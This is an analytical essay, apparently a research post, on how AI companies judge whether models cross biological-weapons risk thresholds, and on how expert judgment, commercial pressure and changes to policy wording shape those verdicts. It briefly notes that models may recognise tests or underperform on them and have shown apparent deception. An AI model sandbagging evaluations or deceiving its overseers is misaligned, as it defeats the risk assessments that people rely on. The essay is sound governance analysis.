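Whole-chain analysis is sensible, but it makes it very hard to establish that a model has crossed a threshold for weapons development, because the assessor needs evidence about nearly every step. A single step where the model's help is missing or doubtful is enough to conclude that it hasn't.

A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose an attack takes five steps, and an assessor is 90% confident, separately for each, that the model gives a novice enough help. If the five judgments are independent, the assessor's confidence in the whole chain is

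0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

An assessor who wanted to be 90% sure before declaring a crossing would not declare one, even though the model looks dangerous at every step. This can happen even when everyone acts in good faith, because the threshold is defined by the end result but the tests measure the parts.

False alarms can discredit later warnings, which is a good reason to demand strong evidence before saying that a threshold has been crossed. But a gap in a model's abilities is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because an attacker might overcome it with hired help or more attempts, and a later model might close it. For example, wrong advice from models held back novices in 2025, but by November 2026 it was disappearing.

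In 2025, the companies avoided the worst of this problem because, in practice, they acted when they could not rule out that the threshold had been crossed, without waiting for proof. Anthropic's policy at the time put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to do without the safeguards, so finding a critical failure in every plan was not enough to justify going without them.

That condition also needs judgment, since no fixed amount of doubt separates Opus 4 from Sonnet 4. It also becomes easier to meet once models pass every quick test, because a developer then can't rule out the danger for any new model. A developer following the rule would add safeguards every time. This may be acceptable for filters that impose little burden, but a rule that halted development whenever anyone was unsure would be much harder to defend or to keep.

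### Warning levels between the thresholds

In June 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5 had met CB-1 but not CB-2, yet it introduced protective measures for both. A proposal published that month took this as a sign that the highest thresholds no longer determine what companies do. Companies make many of the important decisions at their own discretion, before a model clearly crosses a threshold, and outsiders have no promise to hold them to.

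The proposal would keep CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and add intermediate warning levels between them. Each warning level would depend on how much a model reduces particular bottlenecks, so nobody would need to show that it could help with an entire attack. The triggers would be based on measurements such as how long people take to finish a task in an uplift trial or how much human correction the model's work needs. The company would commit to these triggers before seeing the results.

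The main attraction of a warning level is that partial evidence would count in favour of acting. Under CB-2, a company can point to the step a model has failed as a reason not to act. If there were a warning level for the steps the model has passed, the company would have to explain why it wasn't strengthening its safeguards. Outsiders could also follow the company's reasoning more easily. This approach resembles Wohlstetter's advice to match a range of responses to the ambiguity of the information.

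The laboratory trial found no benefit from the models on its main measure, completed workflows, but counting steps suggested that the models helped people get further. A trigger based on steps might have given a warning that the main measure missed. However, the estimated probability that this benefit was real ranged from 81% to 96% depending on the task, so someone would still have to decide how much certainty is enough. Small trials would also still produce results too close to the threshold to tell whether it had been crossed.

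Saturation would also affect intermediate levels. Models would pass the easier levels sooner, and once a company's models had passed all of them, the company would again be arguing about the top one. The choice of bottlenecks also matters, because a model might help an attacker get around a step that nobody was measuring. The proposal's author doesn't claim the expertise to define the levels and accepts that they wouldn't eliminate human judgment.

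Google DeepMind's alert threshold is the closest existing example, although it sits below a critical level rather than between two. It worked in that it prompted safeguards for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think before the company had determined whether the model had reached the critical level. But it did not specify how long further study could take or what the company would do if that study was also inconclusive. Unless a company settles those questions in advance, a warning level gives it an earlier reason to act but leaves the rest of the decision to its experts.

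## How experts decide without a fixed test

Between June and November 2026, Anthropic decided whether each of three new models, Claude Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, had crossed CB-2, its threshold for models that can replace the scarce specialists needed to develop a novel weapon. It had not set any test result in advance that would decide the question. Its experts weighed the evidence and concluded each time that the model had not crossed the threshold, but the company still restricted access to the model's biological abilities. These decisions are probably the fullest public record of expert judgment about AI biological risk.

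### The evidence on Mythos 5

Most of the evidence came from people working with the model. Specialists in biological and chemical defence, including a panel from Deloitte, tried to get dangerous help from it and rated its responses. Five teams of three, each with a biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of language models, wrote scenarios for a catastrophic attack. Ten chemists with PhDs worked separately on a novel chemical agent, seven with the model and three with only the internet. Anthropic also ran two automated tests on unpublished biological data, so the model could not have memorised the answers. On one, a design task, the model matched the top performers among 57 people who had taken the same test.

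The strongest evidence that the model had crossed the threshold came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists with PhDs each worked for 16 hours with an expert user of the model, planning how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three teams had a specialist in plant disease and three had a general microbiologist. Two of the three generalist teams outscored every specialist team on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

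That is close to what CB-2 describes, but six teams are very few. If specialist knowledge had made no difference and the ranking was pure luck, the chance of generalists taking the top two places would have been

3/6 × 2/5 = 1/5

If the specialists had kept a modest advantage, the chance of this result would have been lower, perhaps 1 in 10. So the result is some evidence that the model erased their advantage, but it is only about twice as likely in that case. Anthropic also doesn't describe any teams that worked without the model, so specialists might have had little advantage on this task to begin with.

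Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the threshold, mainly because of two weaknesses. The first was that the model recombined published ideas well but rarely produced anything reviewers considered new, and its designs were often needlessly complicated. The second was poor strategic judgment. The model accepted whatever framing the user supplied, carried out plans despite flaws it had already identified, and gave optimistic timelines that reviewers had to make it retract. Checks found at least one critical gap in every plan from the five teams. Nobody could test the model's designs in a laboratory, which the company counts as a further limitation of the evidence.

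Two broader beliefs also influenced the decision. Anthropic thinks, based on its experience with software engineering, that models do worse in real work than on tests with clear answers, so it gave high scores less weight. It also thinks that getting the best science out of a model takes both scientific expertise and skill with models. Anthropic says its evaluations captured neither effect.

The point about expertise doesn't fit CB-2 well, because that threshold concerns a team with millions of dollars, which could hire people with both kinds of skill. Such a team might also supply its own strategic judgment and need the model only for a missing piece of technical knowledge. Mowshowitz makes a similar objection to Anthropic's August Risk Report. He thinks the model's poor strategic judgment is a weak reason to expect little from a single conversation with it, because an attacker may be held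 up by one specific gap.

Anthropic's subject-matter experts wrote up the findings, colleagues criticised them, and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final determination. The company called the decision "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

### What "not crossed" left out

On May 26, Anthropic changed the wording of its threshold from "significantly help" to "functionally substitute". Two weeks later, on June 9, it published its verdict on Mythos 5 under the new wording. Anthropic says in the June system card that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", so the model would probably have met the earlier wording on that point.

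The revision also made the threshold easier to cross in one respect. The threat model in the February Risk Report concerned weapons far more damaging than COVID-19, but the revised threshold covers weapons that are comparably damaging, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the old threshold as a whole.

The summary ratings, "not crossed" and "low", also obscured a large change in Anthropic's assessment. In February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could not give uplift to well-resourced actors trying to produce novel weapons, and it rated the risk as low, with substantial uncertainty. By June, it thought its newest model could give such actors significant uplift. It still rated the risk as low, though higher than for any earlier model. Anthropic published much of its written reasoning, which was far more informative than the ratings.

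### Mythos 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic published the scale that its experts used to rate Mythos 5.1. A model gets 0 for uplift if it offers nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search, 2 if it saves an expert meaningful time, 3 if its help is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and 4 if it offers rare insights that few experts could provide. Two of the three chemists gave the model 3, and the third gave it 0. Their average would be 2, a score that none of them gave. The biologists' median was also 2.

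The chemist who gave a 0 might have been the most rigorous of the three, or the least skilled at getting help from the model. If getting good science out of a model takes as much skill as Anthropic says, a rating depends partly on how well the rater can use the model.

No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4. The company has not committed to treating a 4 as a tripwire, though it looks like a natural one because CB-2 concerns world-leading specialists.

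Anthropic repeated the crop exercise with five teams, and this time the two specialist teams did slightly better. But the graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' work from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The company concluded that generalists had largely overcome the gap in expertise, although specialists were still better at spotting small technical problems.

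It found only modest gains over Mythos 5 and said the two weaknesses from June remained. It also reported two more that it considered disqualifying. The model sometimes misreported published findings in ways that only someone familiar with the field would notice. It also gave unhedged estimates and drew up laboratory plans that ignored limits on space or staff.

The red-teamers mostly used an earlier version of the model with its refusals removed, and Anthropic suspects that this version had the weaknesses somewhat more than the released model does. Part of the case for "not crossed" therefore rests on faults that may be milder in the released model. Anthropic saw similar faults in that model too, and says the problem only modestly reduces its confidence.

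In November it reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.2.

By September the list of weaknesses had started to work as an informal test. Anthropic cleared Mythos 5.1 largely by checking it for the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5 below the capability threshold. This makes the next verdict easier to predict, because a model that produced new ideas and challenged bad plans would be much harder to clear. But the list grew from two weaknesses to four in three months, so a model that overcame the original two might still be judged below the threshold.

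### Restricting a model that has not crossed

Anthropic extended its safeguards because it thought a model could fall short of CB-2 and still be dangerous. In June it said that Mythos 5 might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas, and could probably help an expert team develop a novel weapon faster and with a better chance of success. It therefore released the model to the public as Fable 5, with new classifiers that restrict advanced biological research, and planned to give vetted users access to the biological abilities through a separate programme. It applied the same expanded safeguards to the 5.1 models. The product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* still lists possible misuse in biology as one reason for offering a Fable version.

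A stricter response would have made this decision harder. The company could still sell the model, and most of the inconvenience fell on people with harmless biology questions. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* calls the range of questions that sent users to a weaker model "sometimes comically" broad. Anthropic later announced changes that it said substantially reduced these false alarms.

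Mowshowitz now takes such thresholds seriously but not literally. If a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he expects the company to rewrite the threshold or find a way around it. If a model is obviously risky but technically falls short, he expects the company to act as though it had crossed, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made good release decisions so far, but he would still like them to honour a threshold even when that seems pointless, because a company in a hurry to release a model should expect to rationalise.

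### What counts as a "strong argument"

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy defined AI Safety Levels, such as ASL-3, by listing the controls each one required. Anthropic came to think such lists were too rigid for future models. In its recommendations to the industry, it instead asks for a "strong argument" that a model won't add significantly to the risk, and it specifies whose actions the argument has to cover.

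For a model that has crossed CB-1, the developer should consider individuals and relatively small teams who might misuse the product or steal the model weights. For CB-2, the argument must also hold for well-resourced groups. Anthropic expects this to require security roughly equal to SL4, a level that the research organisation RAND defined with highly capable state hackers in mind.

The approach resembles a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its main attraction is that any relevant evidence can count. The developer also can't meet the standard by installing every safeguard on a list if the safeguards don't work.

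But someone has to decide how strong these arguments must be, and for now each company mostly judges its own. Anthropic thinks it would be best for third parties, probably under national regulation, to decide which developers must make these arguments and which arguments are adequate. Independent auditors or standards bodies could do some of this sooner.

If Mythos 5 had crossed CB-2, Anthropic would have had difficulty meeting the standard. The company said in June that a determined and highly sophisticated state attacker could have "a significant chance" of getting at the unprotected model, for example by stealing its weights. Anthropic extended the safeguards regardless of the verdict, but the verdict still mattered because a finding of "crossed" would have required the company to say publicly whether it met its own recommendation, which it probably did not.

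Crossing CB-2 alone would not have required Anthropic to halt development. Its promise to delay development until it has a strong argument applies only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors, and only to models that cross its separate threshold for automating AI research.

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic put numbers on part of its argument about novel weapons, which Mowshowitz sets out and criticises. It estimated a 1–10% chance that any one threat actor makes an attempt, a 1–10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5–20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon or releases it by accident. Multiplying the low figures and then the high figures gives

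0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 1 in 200,000

0.10 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 1 in 500

With about ten such actors, the range would be 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the estimates Mowshowitz cites. The top of the range is 400 times the bottom.

Mowshowitz thinks several of the inputs are too low, especially the chance of accidental release. He also objects to treating 1 in 50 as a high estimate when the whole model is so uncertain. Most usefully, he asks whether the chance of success depends on how much help the AI gives. It surely does, so red-teaming results ought to inform that estimate. If the AI doubled every actor's chance of success, it would double the total risk. The numbers are still only expert judgments, but writing them down lets a critic say which one is wrong.

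### Outside checks

Outsiders have mostly had to rely on what Anthropic publishes. In September a group of reviewers assessed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 and agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed CB-2. But they worried that the subjective ratings behind the verdict might have come from fewer than ten experts.

The reviewers also suspected weak elicitation in the design task. People had been told to spend two to three hours on it, and scientists with the relevant skills earn roughly $150 to $250 an hour. The model had a GPU, two hours of computing and an allowance of a million tokens, which the reviewers priced at $50. They estimated that the people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. Models often do much better on hard problems with a larger budget, but the reviewers couldn't be certain that the smaller budget had lowered the model's score.

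Their agreement is a check on Anthropic's reasoning more than on its evidence, because they saw only what the company chose to publish. They were highly concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the biological risk, although it had given outside testers a version of the model to study other risks. They cited SecureBio's report on a recent Anthropic Risk Report and suggested giving an assessor all the non-public data behind a verdict and answers to follow-up questions. The assessor would then publish its own conclusions.

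A review from another field suggests how much outside scrutiny could add. METR examined the part of the February Risk Report about models automating research, and received non-public material from Anthropic. It agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this, and would probably have disagreed had it relied on that evidence alone. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. An outsider who checked only the conclusion would have missed the problems METR found in the argument.

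Anthropic's rules for such reviews are fairly demanding. Reviewers must understand how evaluations can mislead and have no financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. But according to Mowshowitz, the trust did not use its power to request a review of the August Risk Report. He thinks it should at least do so next time.

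### Simple rules against clinicians

Psychologists have compared expert judgment with fixed rules since the 1950s, and the experts have generally done worse than they expected. Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of a statistical formula, for outcomes such as success in training, reoffending and recovery from mental illness. The formula did at least as well as the clinicians in all but one study.

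Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) confirmed the pattern on a much larger scale in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, a meta-analysis of 136 studies of health and behaviour. Rules were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Depending on the analysis, rules were substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, and clinicians were substantially better in 6–16%. The rules' advantage held against more experienced clinicians and was larger when the information included an interview.

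A 10% advantage is modest, and in many of the studies neither method was clearly better. Still, such a simple method did strikingly well compared with trained people. This is partly because a formula gives the same answer whenever it gets the same facts, while a clinician may weigh them differently on a different day.

Meehl also described when a person should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula predicts from a professor's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to have shown up in the data.

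People see too many "broken legs", or exceptions that justify overruling a formula. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) report in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* that clinicians who could overrule a formula made more bad changes than good ones, and would have done better to follow it every time.

The same standard applies to Anthropic's reasons for discounting its test results. A broken leg is a specific fact that anyone can check and that obviously affects the prediction. The suspicion that red-teamers used a weaker version of Mythos 5.1 comes fairly close, because the company could test both versions. Its belief that models do worse in real work than on tests is much more general. That belief is plausible, and the difficulties novices had in the laboratory in 2025 support it. But it needs closer scrutiny, because the company could use it to discount a high score from any model, however capable.

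### Why the finding carries over only in part

Unlike any AI threshold, the formulas in these studies could be checked against known outcomes. Someone predicting whether prisoners will reoffend can look up thousands who have already left prison, see which facts predicted reoffending, and test the formula on new cases. Nobody has a comparable record of AI models that did or did not help create a novel weapon, so nobody knows whether a red-team rating of 3 predicts anything about a real attack. Anthropic's uplift limit of 2.8 for Claude Opus 4 was itself an expert judgment that the company had turned into a number.

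A rule of this kind can still be more consistent than a committee and harder to bend when a decision is due, but Grove and colleagues' results give no reason to think it will be more accurate.

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) showed that a formula often beats experts even if nobody has fitted its weights to past outcomes. Adding up the relevant facts with equal weight can be enough, as long as someone knows which facts matter and whether each one should raise or lower the total. This method might rank AI models by danger quite well, because experts largely agree that a model is more worrying if it scores higher on a design task or gets better ratings from red-teamers.

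A formula like Dawes's would not determine where in the ranking to draw the line. Dawes could check his formulas against what happened, and for many of his problems a good ranking was enough. A university with 50 places, for example, can admit the 50 highest-scoring applicants. But a company deciding on CB-2 has to know how dangerous a model is in absolute terms, which a ranking does not measure.

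The studies also compare ways of combining information, but much of the experts' work on CB-2 is finding information, so the research gives no reason to replace red-teamers with a rule. There is some reason to be wary of the next stage, when a few people form an overall impression from all the ratings and scores.

### How well experts forecast

Some experts forecast well. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports against what later happened. The analysts were very good at telling which events would happen and which wouldn't, and senior analysts were better than junior ones. Their main fault was expressing more doubt than their record justified, especially on harder questions and those that mattered more for policy.

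This helps balance the gloomier research on warning, which concentrates on famous failures. But Mandel and Barnes could score these forecasts because the questions eventually had clear answers, and a verdict of "not crossed" can't be checked that way. If Anthropic's experts resemble the Canadian analysts, the "significant uncertainty" they report may be greater than necessary. They could also be badly overconfident, but there would be little evidence of it unless an attack occurred.

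*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% on the assumption that an AI model could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory work.

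Most of the experts did not expect a model to match such a team before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 already did when SecureBio ran the comparison in 2025. Most of them were wrong by at least five years about a question in their own field, and would presumably have advised a company that it had plenty of time.

Experts made the opposite mistake about the laboratory trial with 153 novices, where they overestimated how much models would help beginners at the bench.

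Together, these errors also cast doubt on the 1.5% estimate, which, taken literally, means that the yearly risk rose fivefold in 2025, when the condition was met. The experts gave that figure when they believed that so high a score was years away, and they may have assumed that a model able to reach it would also be very useful in a laboratory.

Both mistakes came to light because someone asked for a numerical prediction and later compared it with a result. The published reasoning behind the CB-2 verdicts contains almost no such predictions, so Anthropic's experts have no record on this question that anyone could score.

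## How pressure distorts thresholds, tests and verdicts

The experts who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold usually work for the company that wants to sell it. They know that a yes may delay a release or stop a training run. That knowledge could affect their verdict, the tests they run, the wording of the threshold and what the company promises to do if a model crosses it. Most of the documented cases come from Anthropic, which publishes a lot about its own decisions. That openness makes it easier to criticise than its rivals, but isn't evidence that it has behaved worse.

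### The cost of saying "crossed"

Under the policy Anthropic followed until February 2026, if the company had found that a model crossed the threshold that preceded CB-2, it would have needed safeguards that Karnofsky saw no way to build in time. It would then have had to pause or slow down. He says this created "enormous" pressure to declare that its models lacked the relevant abilities and that its safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls.

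His account of the pressure is fairly strong evidence, because he saw it from the inside and it doesn't flatter his employer. However, he was arguing for a policy without the implied pause, and he gave the pressure as one of his reasons. His assurance about the verdicts is harder to rely on, since nobody can see how the company would have judged the same models with nothing at stake. There is good evidence that the people making these verdicts felt pressure, but none that it changed a particular verdict.

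Pressure can matter even if everyone is honest. Suppose that acting costs C, and that failing to act on a dangerous model costs M. As with the drought forecasts, acting is worthwhile on average whenever

probability that the model is dangerous > C / M

Let M be 100. If a verdict of "crossed" only switches on filters that cost 1, any probability above 1% justifies it. If the same verdict halts development at a cost of 40, the probability must be above 40%. An expert who puts the probability at 10% would reasonably want the filters and oppose the halt. But under a tripwire, the expert judges only whether the model has crossed the threshold. If "yes" means a halt, the expert can avoid it only by saying "no", so the verdict partly reflects the cost of the response.

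This suggests that verdicts are most trustworthy when the safeguards already exist. In its May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic says it may analyse a threshold crossing in less detail once it has the safeguards to keep the risk low, because less then depends on the answer. For CB-1, the ASL-3 protections had already been running for a year, so the company had little to gain by arguing that a model was below that threshold.

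### Late tests, weak tests and tests not run

In October 2024, a year after its first policy took effect, Anthropic reviewed its compliance and published a short list of failures. It had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It had replaced the placeholder tasks in its test of autonomous abilities without amending the policy, though the policy arguably required an amendment. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, and the tests in one domain weren't designed to establish the required buffer. Anthropic judged that these failures posed minimal risk.

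The three days hardly matter, but the missing techniques are more serious because weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. The fuller account was in an internal report, so outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's claim that the effect was small.

None of these failures shows commercial pressure at work. Anthropic says the delay gave its teams time to improve their elicitation, and that the three-month schedule had pushed them to test often instead of thoroughly. On that account, the pressure came from the policy. The company concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of compliance, and it extended the testing interval to six months. This was a sensible way to fix a rushed schedule, but a company that simply found its rules inconvenient would do the same, and an outsider can't tell from the published record which reason applied.

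Anthropic has since added some checks. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) provides for an outside review, about once a year, of whether the company followed its main procedures. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer must be able to reach a board member. These checks would probably catch a late test but are less likely to catch a weak one, because the annual review covers procedure and not whether the conclusions were right.

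A company can also decide which tests to skip. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic ran only automated biological tests, with no expert red-teaming or uplift trials. It reasoned that the new model was less capable overall than Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model it had already judged to be below the novel-weapons threshold. The scores mostly support this, although Opus 4.8 did better on two measures.

Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, accepts the reasoning but would have preferred that Anthropic keep testing manually. He also warns of a pattern in which a company holds back its strongest model as too dangerous, then cites that model as a reason to take no extra care with the next one. He doesn't think this happened with Opus 4.8. The model came out only six weeks after the previous Opus, and a company releasing models that quickly has a reason to prefer tests that don't need people.

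Models may also recognise a test or underperform on it, so a low score can mislead even a company that wants the truth.

### The novel-weapons threshold before and after May 2026

Two days before publishing the Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic changed the wording of CB-2. The table compares the two versions, which the card shows side by side. A change loosens the rule if it makes the threshold harder for a model to cross, and tightens the rule if it makes it easier.

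| Element | Until May 2026 | Since May 2026 | Effect on the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of help | The model can "significantly help" | The model can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts | Looser |
| Part of the work | Creating or obtaining a weapon, and deploying it | The whole process from design to deployment | Looser |
| Who gets the help | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team | Unclear |
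| Harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Tighter |
| Baseline | Not stated | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 | Tighter |

The change of user could make the threshold easier or harder to cross. A richer team needs less help from the model, which makes crossing easier, but the old wording mentioned moderately resourced teams only as an example and may already have covered richer ones.

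The new threshold covers less destructive weapons than the old one, so Mowshowitz is wrong to call it "strictly harder" to cross. A model that could replace a top specialist in making a weapon about as destructive as COVID-19 would cross the new threshold but not the old one. The new threshold is harder to cross in another respect, because giving a team significant help towards a far worse weapon no longer counts unless the model could replace a specialist.

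The loosening probably matters more in practice. Red-teamers and uplift trials can provide evidence about how much a model helps, but no test can show whether the resulting weapon would be as bad as COVID-19 or far worse. Assessors will therefore spend most of their effort on how much the model helps, which is the part of the threshold that became harder to meet.

Mowshowitz's other objections are better. He points out that a shortage of world-leading specialists is only one of many obstacles to making a novel weapon, and that a model could reduce several of the others without replacing anyone. He suspects that a well-funded national programme would have a chance with only second-tier virologists. He also sees no obvious reason to require that the team can do everything from start to finish.

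Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which keeps the new wording, says the company revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern", but the system card calls the change a clarification of what the company had always intended. Mowshowitz thinks "revision" is the accurate word. The table supports him because it shows a different level of harm, which a clarification would not normally alter.

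The card also says that the arguments for why earlier models had not crossed the old threshold would apply equally well to the new one. This seems fair for Mythos Preview, whose weaknesses were in scientific reasoning and strategic judgment. But Anthropic didn't say that a model below the new threshold would also have been below the old one, and that became the important question two weeks later, when it conceded that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Mowshowitz had already asked the company to say explicitly if Opus 4.8 crossed the old threshold but not the new one, though he didn't think it did.

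There is no public evidence that Anthropic changed the wording so that Mythos 5 would pass, though the timing looks bad. By then, crossing the threshold would have meant an awkward public statement for the company, not a halt. But Anthropic did little to draw attention to the change, which got one line in the policy's version history. Mowshowitz, who reads these documents closely, learned of it from the system card.

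### Lines that move as models approach

Anthropic had changed other requirements shortly before they would have applied. On May 14, 2025, in the month it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered, and the new version also excluded sophisticated insiders acting on their own.

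Anthropic argued that novices were more likely to get an unprotected model through a jailbreak that worked for everyone than through theft by an employee. This is a good argument about the biological threat, but it would have been more convincing a year earlier, when the company didn't yet have to meet the standard.

Something similar happened with Anthropic's thresholds for automating AI research. On February 10, 2026, the company said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of the two, which concerned the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it replaced both thresholds with a single one close to the higher threshold.

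Anthropic had promised that if a model crossed the lower threshold, it would explain in detail how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. It dropped that promise as well, although at the launch of Claude Opus 4.5 it had separately promised to write a report on this risk for every clearly more capable frontier model, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. The rewrite had also been under discussion for a year, so Opus 4.6 can't have prompted it.

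One response to thresholds that drift like this is a retroactive if-then commitment, which holds companies to what people would have promised a few years ago, before any company had such a model to protect. Someone writing in 2020 might have called for a pause once AI showed what looked like deception, and models have since done that or come close. Under this approach, coming close is enough, because developers should restrict a system when it looks potentially dangerous, without waiting for certainty.

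This is useful for noticing drift, but it would make a poor rule. Nobody wrote most of these promises, so people today would have to invent them and would tend to choose ones that support their present views. Old fears can also be wrong. A biological commitment from 2020 might well have named the ability to outperform virologists at troubleshooting as a trigger for action. OpenAI's o3 had that ability in 2025, but the laboratory trial that summer found no clear benefit for novices from models of the same period.

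Some changes to thresholds therefore reflect learning. Anthropic's first policy treated early signs that a model could copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company decided that these abilities, at the level it had first chosen, didn't justify ASL-3 safeguards, and made them a trigger for further testing instead. That may well have been right. But developers decide for themselves whether a threshold that would restrict them was badly set, and they usually decide when a model is close to reaching it.

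### The dropped commitment to pause

The largest change, on February 24, 2026, was to the response itself. Anthropic had committed in its first policy, in 2023, to pause training or delay release whenever its models advanced faster than its ability to follow the matching safety procedures.

That promise always had an exception, which later became broader. Williams and Freund trace its history in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written in their own names for the research organisation GovAI. The 2023 version applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was heading for a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI could help prevent. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including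 from its own models, and press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund conclude that all of the company's commitments were conditional in principle, though the condition was in a footnote.

In version 3.0 Anthropic removed the language that implied a pause. Its main reason is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses to build protections while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the one that paused will lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation hasn't arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare for. It therefore split its old requirements into plans it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, and recommendations it "cannot commit to following" alone.

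Anthropic added three commitments that depend on competitors. If it has a clear lead with a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If all of its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay. In April the company clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks it should.

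As Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if its competitors had weaker ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if others do, or if it has a clear lead. The change affects what it will do about more capable models, including security against state-backed theft, which it now only recommends. It did not weaken any protection already in place.

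For biological weapons, the collective-action argument depends on what rivals have released. A pause by Anthropic prevents very little if an attacker can get the same help from an unprotected model elsewhere, but a lot if only Anthropic's model can give that help, at least until a rival catches up. The old exception partly accounted for this by applying only when another developer had reached the threshold or was about to. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is now willing to reach dangerous thresholds first. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change by describing a situation in which others go ahead and Anthropic adds no risk of its own. His argument supports following rivals across a threshold but gives little support for crossing it before them.

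### GovAI's mixed assessment

Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively but became more positive after a closer look. Their main concern is that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A release in breach of the old promise would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators. They think Anthropic would not face the same reaction if it admitted in a Risk Report that the risk was unacceptable and justified the release anyway. A pause would also have credibly signalled that Anthropic took the danger seriously. But they had already thought a pause unlikely, so they consider the loss smaller than some other critics do.

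They also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without offering anything in exchange. They say that if only regulation can solve a collective action problem, as Anthropic argues, then Anthropic should campaign for it harder than it has. It could also have made more promises that don't depend on rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before releasing models above a certain level.

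They favour the rewrite after comparing three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, and so fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception when the time came, but then it would have had a reason to argue that its model added little risk even if it added a lot. Or it could drop the promise openly, as the rewrite does, and publish more about its reasoning. They value the new Risk Reports particularly for covering models that the company uses only internally.

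The comparison would be persuasive if those were the only options, but their own suggestions show that there were others. Anthropic could have given up the general pause and still made a demanding but achievable promise for biology, such as not releasing a model above CB-2 to the public without filters it had tested to a stated standard.

### The charge of broken trust

Many critics who accepted the change still objected to how Anthropic had presented the old policy. Mowshowitz collects their arguments and largely agrees with them. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thinks the original policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should hold the company to account for breaking a promise. He says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

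When a critic complained that Anthropic's policy didn't make clear when the company would pause, Evan Hubinger, one of its researchers, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read it. Hubinger has since said that he was describing the conditions, not promising that they would never change. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, accused Anthropic and its staff of using the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary promises when governments were more open to regulation.

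Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, disputes parts of this. He thinks the Hubinger exchange is a poor example, and says that no version of the policy explained clearly what a "commitment" meant or what would happen if Anthropic broke one. But he concedes that much of the first policy, and many statements by employees in 2023 and 2024, made the promises sound far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He calls this poor judgement and counts himself among those responsible. Karnofsky also accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression that it had bound itself.

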